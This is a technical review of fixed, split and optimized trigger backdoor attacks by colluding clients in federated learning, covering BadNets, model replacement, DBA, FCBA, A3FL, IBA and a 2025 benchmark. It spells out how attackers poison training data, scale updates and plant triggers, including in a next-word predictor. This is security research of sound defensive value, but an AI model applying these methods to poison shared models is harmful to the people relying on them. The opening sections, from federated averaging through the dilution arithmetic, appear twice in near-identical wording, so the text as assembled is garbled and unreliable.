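# Fixed single-trigger backdoor attacks by colluding clients in federated learning

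## How the shared-trigger attack works and where it came from, 2017 to 2019

Federated learning (FL) trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner's device, called a client, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes from all the clients. A backdoor attack makes the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a feature the attacker picked, while the model behaves normally on other inputs.

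In the simplest version, every client the attacker controls stamps the same fixed pattern, such as a small white square, on some of its training images and relabels those images as one chosen class. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this a fixed-pattern attack in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for backdoors in federated learning. Later researchers split the pattern into pieces or recomputed it during training, and presented the results as improvements.

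### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, since phones hold photos and typed messages that people would rather not upload. Training runs in rounds. In round t the server sends the current model, a long list of parameters written θ(t), to K clients picked at random. Client i trains a copy on its own data, ends up with parameters θi(t), and returns the difference Δi = θi(t) − θ(t). The server then averages the differences and adds the result to the global model:

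θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (η/K) · Σ Δi

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves toward the average. With η = 1, the new model is the mean of the K local models. This rule is called federated averaging (FedAvg).

The original version gives more weight to clients with more data. The formula above weights all clients equally, which Dao and colleagues prefer because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh had already pointed out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) that a client can inflate its weight by cloning its examples.

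### From BadNets to federated learning

The stamped pattern predates its use in federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the case where a customer pays an outside firm to train a neural network and gets back one with a backdoor. The malicious trainer controls the entire training set, so there is no honest participants' data to dilute the poisoned images. Using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added copies of some images with a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. They first checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary digits, so no clean image could set off the trigger by accident.

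With the single-pixel trigger and one chosen wrong label, the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of stamped digits. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer testing on clean digits would have noticed nothing. The same method worked on street signs with sticker-sized triggers (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), and the network read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also found that the digit network had first-layer filters that responded to the trigger, and that the sign network had neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Training therefore makes a network memorize the pattern in a fairly literal sense, by building a small detector for the trigger and connecting it to the wrong label.

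Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues brought backdoors into FL with *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which circulated in 2018 and came out at a conference in 2020. Dao and colleagues cite it for the fixed-pattern attack, but most of its experiments used "semantic backdoors", which need no change to the input. An image classifier learned to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. A next-word predictor learned to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Only one experiment used the pixel pattern from *BadNets*. The attacker added it to 5 images in every batch of 64 and relabeled those images as birds.

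They ran that experiment only "for completeness" because a stamped trigger requires the attacker to interfere twice, once during training and again when using the model. Someone who can alter the image at the second stage could fool an untouched model with an adversarial example, a perturbation computed to cause a mistake. Gu and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, because part of a neural network's purpose is to treat inputs with some particular property differently. The stamp is also practical because it works on any image and the attacker decides exactly when it fires.

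Early papers on colluding clients defined backdoors differently. Fung and colleagues defined a backdoor as a secret pattern combined with relabeling, and had it planted by "sybils", many accounts run by one adversary. This is close to the modern fixed-pattern attack. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the attackers tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, without adding a pattern to the images.

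### The attack, step by step

The attacker fully controls a few clients. It chooses their training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, and it can edit the resulting parameters before sending them. It has no control over the server's averaging rule or the honest clients. Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses.

1. The attacker settles on a pattern, a position and a target label, and gives all three to every compromised client.
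2. When the server selects a compromised client, that client stamps the pattern on part of each training batch and changes those labels to the target. The rest of the batch keeps its true labels.
3. The client trains on the mixture in the ordinary way. The stamp is the one thing that all the relabeled images have in common, so the easiest way to fit them is to tie the stamp to the target label.
4. The client returns its update, either as it stands or scaled up.
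5. Once the server has averaged the updates, the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new image and submits it to the shared model.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 of the clean images in step 2 to train the pixel-pattern backdoor, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most images as birds. The stamp also has to go on the raw image, before the software rescales the pixel values, because an attacker would put it there in real use. Dao and colleagues found that most published attack code gets this order wrong.

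The colluding clients only need to share the trigger pattern, its position, and the target label. Each can train on different data, as it would if the attacker had taken over separate people's phones. They don't need to exchange messages in each round, because every poisoned update pushes the model toward the same association between trigger and label, and updates from different clients in different rounds reinforce each other. By contrast, optimized triggers such as A3FL and IBA require the clients to share a new pattern or pattern generator whenever the trigger changes.

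A small experiment by Fung and colleagues shows how much a second colluder can add, though it used relabeled data with no trigger. Ten honest clients each held examples of a single digit, while the malicious clients trained on 1s labeled as 7s. The model misread 35.9% of 1s with one malicious client and 96.2% with two. The setup favored the attacker because only one honest client had any 1s to counter the false labels.

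### Why unscaled poison is so thin

Suppose the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server samples 10 per round. On average a round contains one attacker, but the number varies. Sun and colleagues note that it follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that governs drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back. The chance of drawing no attacker at all is

(90/100) · (89/99) · … · (81/91) ≈ 0.33

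so about a third of rounds are entirely clean. Around 41% have exactly one attacker, and the remaining 26% or so have two or more.

If each attacker poisons 20 of every 64 samples, the rate Dao and colleagues use, and all clients hold equal amounts of data, the poisoned share in a round with one attacker is 20/64 divided by 10, or about 3%. The attack in *BadNets* worked with 10% of the training set poisoned, but its attacker ran all the training, with no clean rounds in between. The 3% somewhat understates the attacker's influence, because a compromised client can train for longer than it should. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers made six passes over their data, while honest clients made two.

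"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" concluded that data poisoning alone doesn't work against federated learning, because averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and the model soon forgets the rest. In the paper's pixel-pattern test, data poisoning left backdoor accuracy at 10%, the level expected from guessing. However, the paper's own numbers show why it would be premature to conclude that unscaled attacks fail in general.

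## How the shared-trigger attack works and where it came from, 2017 to 2019

Federated learning (FL) trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners' devices, called clients, each compute a change to the model from their own data and send only that change to a central server, which combines the changes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the shared model so that it gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a feature the attacker chose, but otherwise behaves normally.

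In the simplest version of the attack, every client the attacker controls stamps the same fixed trigger pattern, such as a small white square, on some of its training images and relabels those images as one chosen class. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this a fixed-pattern attack in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for backdoors in FL. Other researchers have since split the pattern into pieces or recomputed it during training, and presented these changes as improvements.

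### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, since phones hold photos and typed messages that people would rather not upload. Training runs in rounds. In round t the server sends the current model, a long list of parameters written θ(t), to K clients picked at random. Client i trains a copy on its own data, ends up with parameters θi(t), and returns the difference Δi = θi(t) − θ(t). The server averages the differences and adds the result to the global model:

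θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (η/K) · Σ Δi

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves toward the average. With η = 1, the new model is the mean of the K local models. This rule is called FedAvg, short for federated averaging.

The original version gives more weight to clients with more data. The formula above weights all clients equally, which Dao and colleagues prefer because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh had already pointed out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) that a client can inflate its weight just by cloning its examples.

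### From BadNets to federated learning

The stamped pattern is older than its use in FL. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and gets back one with a backdoor. The malicious trainer holds the entire training set, so there are no honest participants to weaken the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added copies of some with a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. They gave the copies wrong labels and retrained the network. They had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary digits, so no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident.

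With the single-pixel trigger and one chosen wrong label, the network gave that label to at least 99.91% of stamped digits. Its error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points, so a customer testing on clean digits would have noticed nothing. The same method worked on street signs. With a sticker-sized yellow square, bomb image or flower image as the trigger, the network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also found filters in the digit network's first layer that responded to the trigger, and neurons in a late layer of the sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. The networks had memorized the pattern fairly literally, in that training built a small detector for the trigger and tied it to the wrong label.

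*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) brought backdoors into FL. It circulated in 2018 and came out at a conference in 2020. Most of its experiments used "semantic" backdoors, which need no change to the input, although Dao and colleagues cite it for the fixed-pattern attack. An image classifier learned to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. A next-word predictor learned to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Only one experiment used the pixel pattern of Gu and colleagues. The attacker added it to 5 images in every batch of 64 and relabeled them as birds.

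They ran that experiment only "for completeness" because a stamped trigger requires the attacker to interfere twice, once during training and again when using the model. Someone who can alter the image at the second stage could already fool an untouched model with an adversarial example, a perturbation computed to cause a mistake. Gu and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, because part of a neural network's purpose is to treat inputs with some particular property differently. The stamp is also practical because it works on any image and lets the attacker decide exactly when to activate the backdoor.

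Other early papers on colluding clients also defined backdoors in different ways. Fung and colleagues defined a backdoor as a secret pattern plus relabeling, and had "sybils", many accounts run by one adversary, carry out the attack. This is close to the modern fixed-pattern attack. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues instead tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, without adding a pattern to the images.

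### The attack, step by step

The attacker fully controls a few clients. It chooses their training data, their learning rate and the number of passes they make over the data, and it can edit the resulting parameters before sending them. It can't change the server's averaging rule or interfere with the honest clients. Dao and colleagues add that it doesn't know what rule the server uses.

1. The attacker settles on a pattern, a position and a target label, and gives all three to every compromised client.
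2. When the server selects a compromised client, that client stamps the pattern on part of each training batch and changes those labels to the target. The rest of the batch keeps its true labels.
3. The client trains on the mixture in the ordinary way. The stamp is the one thing that all the relabeled images have in common, so the easiest way to fit them is to tie the stamp to the target label.
4. The client returns its update, either as it stands or scaled up.
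5. Once the server has averaged the updates, the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new image and submits it to the shared model.

The clean images in step 2 are important. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 of them to train the pixel-pattern backdoor, because otherwise the model overfitted and classified most images as birds. The stamp also has to go on the raw image, before the software rescales the pixel values, because an attacker would put it there in real use. Dao and colleagues found that most of the attacks they examined get this order wrong.

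The colluding clients need to share only the trigger pattern, its position, and the target label. Each can train on different data, as it would if the attacker had taken over separate people's phones. They don't need to communicate in each round, because every poisoned update trains the model to associate the same pattern with the same label, so updates from different clients and rounds reinforce each other. By contrast, attacks that optimize the trigger, such as A3FL and IBA, require the clients to share a new pattern or pattern generator whenever the trigger changes.

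A small experiment by Fung and colleagues illustrates how much an extra colluder can add. The attack relabeled data without using a trigger, and each of the ten honest clients held only one digit. One malicious client training the model to read 1s as 7s caused 35.9% of 1s to be misread, and two caused 96.2%. The setup favored the attacker because only one honest client had any 1s to counteract the attack.

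### Why unscaled poison is so thin

Suppose the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server samples 10 per round. On average a round contains one attacker, but the number varies. Sun and colleagues note that it follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that governs drawing colored balls from an urn without putting them back. The chance of drawing no attacker at all is

(90/100) · (89/99) · … · (81/91) ≈ 0.33

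so about a third of rounds are entirely clean. Around 41% have exactly one attacker, and the remaining 26% or so have two or more.

If each attacker poisons 20 of every 64 samples, the rate that Dao and colleagues use, and all clients hold equal amounts of data, then in a round with one attacker among ten clients the poisoned share is 20/64 divided by 10, or about 3%. Gu and colleagues succeeded with 10% of the training set poisoned, but their attacker ran all the training, with no clean rounds in between. The 3% somewhat understates the attacker's influence, because a compromised client can train for longer than it should. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers made six passes over their data while honest clients made two.

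"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" concluded that simply poisoning the data doesn't work against federated learning, because averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and the model soon forgets the rest. In the paper's pixel-pattern test, data poisoning left backdoor accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing. The conclusion is too strong for unscaled attacks in general, because in the paper's semantic backdoor tests on images, data poisoning did eventually match the stronger method, although it needed 20% of the participants instead of 1%.

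### Model replacement

The stronger method is model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored model, X, which also does well on clean data. It then multiplies its update by a factor γ before sending it, so that the server receives γ(X − θ(t)). Putting this into the averaging formula gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (η/K) · γ · (X − θ(t)) + (η/K) · Σ(benign) Δi

If γ = K/η, the first two terms collapse into X:

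θ(t+1) = X + (η/K) · Σ(benign) Δi

The remainder is the honest clients' contribution, which is close to zero near convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that honest updates may each be large but point in different directions and roughly cancel. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) makes the stricter assumption that each honest client returns nearly the same model it received. Either way, the new global model is approximately X.

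With K = 10 and η = 0.1, γ is 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues get the same value in different notation, dividing by all 100 participants instead of the 10 selected and setting η to 1. In their image experiments, one compromised client selected in a single round immediately raised accuracy on a semantic backdoor to almost 100%. The method also planted the pixel-pattern backdoor. γ doesn't have to be exact, since smaller values also worked well in their word-prediction tests. An attacker who doesn't know K or η can raise γ from round to round while monitoring the backdoor accuracy.

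An update scaled to a hundred times its natural size is conspicuous, and a server that limits the size of updates will weaken it. Scaling also makes coordination necessary again. If two colluders each sent a full-size update in the same round, the model would land at X + (X − θ(t)), well past the target. Both Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues therefore have attackers in the same round divide the update between them.

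### How researchers measure the attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label, leaving out inputs that already belong to that class. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced split triggers, makes this exclusion explicit. The exclusion matters when reading older results, such as the 10% in the failed pixel-pattern test. Birds make up 10% of the images in that dataset, so excluding them would bring the rate closer to zero.

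Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unstamped test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attack that sharply lowers it is easy to notice. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack stops during which ASR stays above a threshold. Dao and colleagues set the threshold at 50%, so a backdoor that never exceeds 50% has a lifespan of zero, however slowly it fades. They also report ASR30, the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack period, because a backdoor takes time to build up and an average over the whole period would obscure the level it reached by the end.

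A single-shot attack poisons the model once, with a scaled-up update, while a multi-shot attack poisons it over many rounds, usually with unscaled updates. Depending on the paper, "single-shot" can mean one client in one round, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues, or every malicious client together in one round, as in Dao and colleagues. Multi-shot attacks differ mainly in how malicious clients are selected. Under random participation, the server samples them like any other clients. Under forced participation, which Xie and colleagues use, the experimenter places them in every attack round, so the clean rounds in the dilution example don't occur.

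### Why the backdoor fades

Once only honest clients are training, a fixed trigger tends to become less effective. Dao and colleagues attribute this to memorization. The natural features of the class do not support the link between one specific pattern and one label, and continued training on correctly labeled images strengthens those features and weakens the link. This is their interpretation, and they did not isolate the effect, but it is consistent with catastrophic forgetting, the already known tendency of a network to lose one task while it trains on another. Honest clients hold no images stamped with the trigger, so their data does not directly contradict it, and the network's trigger detector weakens as a side effect of parameter changes made for other reasons.

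On that account, how fast a backdoor fades depends on how much the parameters move. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early in training, while the model was still changing a lot, vanished quickly, while those planted near convergence lasted. Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate (η) made the fixed pattern take hold sooner but also wash out sooner after the attack, while η = 0.1 produced a backdoor that took hold more slowly and lasted longer.

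### Two meanings of "centralized backdoor"

Papers after 2019 often call the shared-trigger attack a "centralized backdoor", but the term has two meanings. In the introduction to their paper, Xie and colleagues use it for the shared-trigger attack, in which all the malicious clients embed the same complete trigger. In their experiments, it means a single malicious client with the complete trigger, which is better called a single-attacker baseline. They note that several clients could use the attack, but a comparison with one client doesn't show how a split trigger would compare with several colluders who all use the complete trigger.

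## Split triggers and optimized triggers, 2020 to 2024

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) by Xie and colleagues kept the fixed pattern but divided it among the malicious clients. On images, the pattern is four short white bars in the top left corner, arranged two by two. Each of four malicious clients poisons its data with one bar, so no client trains on the complete pattern. At test time, the attacker stamps all four bars on an image.

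They tested DBA on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small color photos in ten classes), Tiny-ImageNet (somewhat larger photos in 200 classes) and a table of consumer loans. In the loan data, three attackers each set two of six unimportant features to values slightly above their normal maximum.

The complete pattern achieved a higher ASR than any single piece, even though it had never appeared in training. In one MNIST example, the model still classified a 4 correctly with any one bar on it, but classified it as a 2, the target label, with all four bars. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the way federated averaging pools information scattered across clients, including pieces of a trigger.

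The position of the bars also mattered. DBA did poorly with one bar in each corner of the image, perhaps because the bars were too far apart for convolutional layers, which process small neighborhoods of pixels. With no gap between the bars, the backdoor faded faster on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues therefore recommended leaving some space between them.

### Four attackers against one

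Xie and colleagues claimed that DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack with the complete trigger. In the attack they used for comparison, a single malicious client stamped all four bars. To make the comparison fair, they kept DBA's total number of trigger pixels between 96.4% and 99.2% of the single attacker's.

However, each DBA image carries only a quarter of the pattern, so matching the number of poisoned pixels gives DBA about four times as many poisoned images. DBA also uses four malicious clients instead of one. The multi-shot tests forced the malicious clients into each round of ten, and honest clients filled the remaining places. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier dilution example, DBA poisoned about 12.5% of a round's data on MNIST, compared with about 3% for the single attacker.

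With these advantages, DBA had a higher ASR on all four datasets. Its ASR was also higher on images when the bars were replaced with the letters of a logo or a pair of glasses cut into four parts.

The single-shot tests used model replacement, with each attacker sending one update scaled by a factor of 100. On MNIST, the four DBA clients sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent its update in round 18. The DBA clients had to take turns so that their scaled updates didn't overshoot. Both attacks reached a high ASR at first, but after 50 more rounds it was 89% for DBA and 21% for the single attacker.

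The claim that DBA was harder to detect was based on tests in which RFA and FoolsGold, two aggregation rules designed to limit malicious updates, held back the single attacker more than they held back DBA.

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues tried to equalize the number of injections. The single attacker now sent as many scaled updates as the DBA clients did together, with proportionally less poison in each. They did this in two ways:

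- When they reduced the share of poisoned samples in each batch, DBA did better on the loans and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.
- When they instead gave the single attacker a fraction of its local data for each update, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

They described the first version as "not a totally fair comparison" because one malicious client attacked several times while each DBA client attacked only once. They were defending DBA against an unfavorable result, but DBA's lead disappeared on two of the four datasets, which suggests that the number of injections explained at least part of that lead. Neither version compared DBA with four clients that each used the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, later ran that comparison and attributed DBA's single-shot advantage to its four injections rather than to splitting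 the trigger into four pieces.

### Fourteen attackers against four

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended DBA with the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA). FCBA also cuts the pattern into four pieces, but gives each attacker a different combination of them. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, it leaves out the empty one, which is just a clean image, and the complete pattern, which is saved for test time. That leaves 14 attackers, of whom four hold one piece each, six hold two and four hold three. The larger and overlapping fragments were meant to teach the model a more complete version of the pattern, so that the backdoor would fade more slowly.

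Liu and colleagues tested only scaled, single-shot attacks. They considered DBA's multi-shot test unrealistic, because an attacker can't make the server select its clients in every round. They then measured the attack success rate after 120 rounds of honest training.

| Dataset | FCBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB | 57.8% | 0.95% |

The GTSRB result is striking, but FCBA, like DBA before it, beat its predecessor with a larger group of attackers. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of poisoned pixels similar, but FCBA used 14 malicious clients, while a four-piece split needs only four. Neither paper tested the same group of attackers with the complete trigger.

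### Computing a trigger from the model

Other researchers changed how the attacker chooses the pattern. A clean model does not particularly associate a white square with birds, so poisoned training has to create the whole association. With an optimized trigger, some of that association exists before the poisoning starts. The attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the trigger's pixels by gradient descent, so that adding the trigger to an image raises the model's score for the target class. The same technique is used to make adversarial examples.

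The resulting trigger contains features that the model already associates with the target class. Poisoning then only has to strengthen an existing association, which takes fewer malicious updates. The backdoor may also last longer, because honest clients' images of the target class can help preserve those features.

This blurs the distinction that Bagdasaryan and colleagues drew between backdoors and adversarial examples. An optimized trigger may achieve some of its ASR even on an unpoisoned model. This effect is much smaller for a fixed white square, so comparing the two triggers' ASR doesn't measure only how well each attack implants a backdoor.

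### A3FL: a patch that anticipates unlearning

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, argued that fixed triggers work poorly when the attacker has few clients, and fade quickly after the attack, because they are not adapted to changes in the global model. They thought earlier optimized triggers lost much of their effect when the server averaged the updates, because attackers had tuned them using only the compromised clients' local models.

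An attacker can't predict the global model exactly, since it doesn't know what the honest clients will send. A3FL instead prepares for an especially bad case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. A compromised client makes a copy of the current global model θ(t) and trains this copy, θ′(t), to give triggered images their true labels. It then looks for a patch δ that fools both models, by minimizing the average over its own images of

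L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; θ(t)) + λ · L(x ⊕ δ, ỹ; θ′(t))

Here x ⊕ δ is image x with the patch stamped on it, and ỹ is the target label. L is the loss, which is small when the model confidently gives the target label, and λ is the weight given to the unlearning copy. The client alternates between improving the patch and training the copy to resist it. It then poisons 25% of its data with the final patch and trains as in a fixed-pattern attack.

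Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server sampled ten per round. The attackers were active only during the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, and only when the server selected them. When one client was compromised and the server clipped large updates, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75%, while the best of four competing attacks reached 13.9%. With five compromised clients, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% after 1,000 further rounds of honest training, while the ASRs of the other attacks soon fell below 50%.

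Two of the attacks compared with A3FL used fixed triggers, but neither was the plain fixed-pattern attack. One was DBA. A single-client test is of little use for judging it, because one client can't replace four attackers that each use a different piece of the trigger. The other was Neurotoxin, which poisons only parameters that honest clients rarely change. A3FL's advantage was largest when the attacker controlled very few clients, and in many cases the other attacks caught up once the attacker controlled more.

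In another test, they varied the weight of the simulated unlearning from 0, which switches it off, to 1. With update clipping, this changed ASR by only about half a percentage point, so most of A3FL's success in that setting seems to come from optimizing the patch against the current global model. The test measured ASR during the attack, though, so the simulation could still affect how long the backdoor lasts.

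### IBA: a different perturbation for every image

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues presented the Irreversible Backdoor Attack (*IBA*) at the same 2023 conference as A3FL. They objected that earlier attacks used triggers that people could easily see, needed many malicious clients or scaled updates, and faded once the attacker left. In IBA, the attacker trains a second neural network, the generator, which takes an image and produces a perturbation to add to it, so the trigger varies between images instead of being one fixed pattern. A limit on how much any pixel may change keeps the perturbation hard to see.

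The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious client trains the generator but sends the server only clean updates until the perturbations fool its local model 85% of the time. An optimized trigger can therefore reach this rate without any poisoning, although the limit on pixel changes is still loose in this phase, at 0.3.

In the second phase, the client trains its model on both clean and perturbed images and starts sending poisoned updates. It gradually lowers the limit to 0.05, so the model must learn to respond to a weaker perturbation. It also retrains the generator occasionally to keep up with the global model. The attack succeeded on 87% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images and 99% of perturbed MNIST images when one malicious client took part in every tenth round and the server used plain FedAvg.

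Nguyen and colleagues compared IBA's durability with DBA's. They gave DBA four malicious clients and IBA one, had each client take part once every ten rounds, and didn't scale the updates. On MNIST, both attacks had success rates above 99% when the attackers left. After 250 more rounds, IBA's rate was 99.1% and DBA's was 38.6%. On CIFAR-10, IBA's rate fell from 87.5% to 83.2% and DBA's from 69.6% to 42.6%.

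IBA performed better with fewer attackers, so the budget problem in the DBA and FCBA papers doesn't explain this result. But IBA also had the advantage of poisoning only parameters that ordinary training rarely updates, much as Neurotoxin does, while DBA's clients had no such restriction. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the generated trigger from the effect of choosing those parameters. DBA was the only attack in the comparison with a static trigger, and it used the split version.

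Other researchers also described fixed triggers as outdated. In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote that some defenses could easily detect and filter universal triggers, and proposed their own trigger generator. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeated A3FL's argument that fixed triggers often fail as the global model changes. These were reasonable readings of the published results, but the A3FL and IBA results mainly showed improvements over split or modified versions of the fixed trigger. Dao and colleagues later compared both attacks with the plain fixed trigger.

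### The costs of optimizing

A fixed trigger takes no computation to produce. In A3FL, a compromised client spends 40 epochs optimizing the patch, while ordinary local training in the same experiments takes two. Each update to the patch also requires calculations through two models, the current one and the unlearning copy. IBA has to train a generator and periodically retrain it. An attacker with its own servers can easily handle the extra computation, but it could strain a hijacked phone.

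Coordination is harder too. When the server selects several compromised clients in one A3FL round, one of them optimizes the patch and the others use it. The patch depends on the global model the server has just sent out, so the attacker can't distribute it in advance. The clients need a private channel to share it, and those waiting for the patch can't start their poisoned training until it arrives. Lian and colleagues count such a channel, and the need for clients to take part at the same time, as burdens on an attacker in a deployed network. DBA and FCBA avoid both because the attackers can agree on who holds which piece before training starts.

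IBA's trigger is also harder to use than a fixed pattern. A fixed pattern can be a physical sticker, as in Gu and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, and anyone who knows the pattern can apply it. With IBA, the attacker has to run the generator on each image and alter its pixels very slightly, which requires access to the digital image before the model receives it.

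## Fixed, split and optimized triggers compared, 2025 and 2026

None of the DBA, FCBA, A3FL and IBA papers compared its attack with several colluders all using the plain fixed trigger. Dao and colleagues made this comparison in July 2025, when they ran the main types of attack under the same conditions.

In their main tests, 10% of clients were malicious, and the server sampled them at random like the other clients. Each malicious client held different data, stamped 20 of the 64 images in every training batch and returned its update unscaled. The attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training.

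For CIFAR-10, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the fixed trigger was a 5×5 patch. The other dataset was FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in which each of 3,550 clients holds one person's writing. For FEMNIST, the server sampled 30 clients per round, and the patch was 4×4. DBA's pieces together had as many pixels as the complete patch.

The comparison also included an edge-case attack, the kind introduced in *Attack of the Tails*. Instead of stamping a pattern on ordinary images, the attacker relabels unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have. These were the results with no defense in place:

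| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR30 | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST ASR30 | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Split trigger (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 means that ASR was still above 50% when the experiment ended.

The fixed patch beat the split trigger on both datasets, and on FEMNIST the split trigger hardly worked. The patch also did better in single-shot tests. This is compatible with the findings of Xie and colleagues, although Dao and colleagues wrote that it "directly contradicts" them. Xie and colleagues compared four attackers holding pieces of the trigger with one holding all of it, while Dao and colleagues gave both attacks the same share of malicious clients.

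Optimized triggers were far ahead on CIFAR-10. But Dao and colleagues found that an optimized trigger could reach an ASR of 60% there before the attacker had poisoned anything. The fixed patch achieved about the same ASR after 300 rounds of poisoning, so a good part of the optimized triggers' lead may come from fooling the model directly, without any backdoor.

On FEMNIST, A3FL did only five points worse than the fixed patch. The benchmark does not report the spread across repeated runs, so it is safest to call this a tie. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grayscale images leave both optimized attacks less room to optimize a trigger. IBA still reached 97.6%, perhaps because it can alter the whole image, while A3FL can change only a 4×4 patch.

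They also say edge-case attacks generally persist longer than fixed patterns, because unusual inputs have features that generalize better than a memorized patch. The FEMNIST lifespans support this, but the CIFAR-10 lifespans don't. The edge-case ASR is also a narrower measure, because the attack works only on the unusual inputs, while an attacker can stamp a patch on any image.

The server's learning rate, η, affects all of these numbers. The fixed patch took hold and faded quickly at a high η, and did both more slowly at η = 0.1. Dao and colleagues recommend that servers use 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. In their tests of defenses, they set η to 0.1 for every method that used a server learning rate. If the undefended runs also used 0.1, that would help explain how a patch with a middling ASR on CIFAR-10 lasted 263 rounds.

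Fixed triggers also worked on text. In experiments by Dao and colleagues, some attackers trained a next-word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious", and others added a fixed sentence to tweets to change how a sentiment classifier labeled them. In both cases, ASR stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack. These attackers poisoned all their data and used model replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how well a fixed phrase would work without scaled updates.

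### Errors in the published attack code

Dao and colleagues also reviewed the code behind earlier attacks. Besides the common mistake of stamping the trigger after rescaling pixel values, they found a related error in A3FL. Its official code let poisoned images take values from −2 to 2, although they say the valid range is 0 to 1. The optimized patch could therefore contain pixels that no real image has. Fixing this made the attack much less effective, though they don't say by how much.

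This casts doubt on the 99.75% ASR that Zhang and colleagues reported for A3FL with a single compromised client. The benchmark's 96.9% doesn't resolve that doubt, because ten of its 100 clients were malicious, and A3FL's main claimed advantage was that it needs very few.

The code for Neurotoxin, one of the attacks compared with A3FL in the 2023 tests, used the same data for poisoned training and testing. Its evaluation also covered only one source class, while most researchers try to get images from all other classes misclassified as the target class.

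Dao and colleagues then combined the fixed trigger with Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last. How well these worked depended on whether the colluders trained on the same dataset. When their data differ, each client using Neurotoxin picks different parameters to poison. Together the clients poison more of the network, including parameters that honest training changes often, so the backdoor fades faster. Separately hijacked phones would hold different data, so tests with a shared dataset probably overstate how much these methods add to a fixed trigger.

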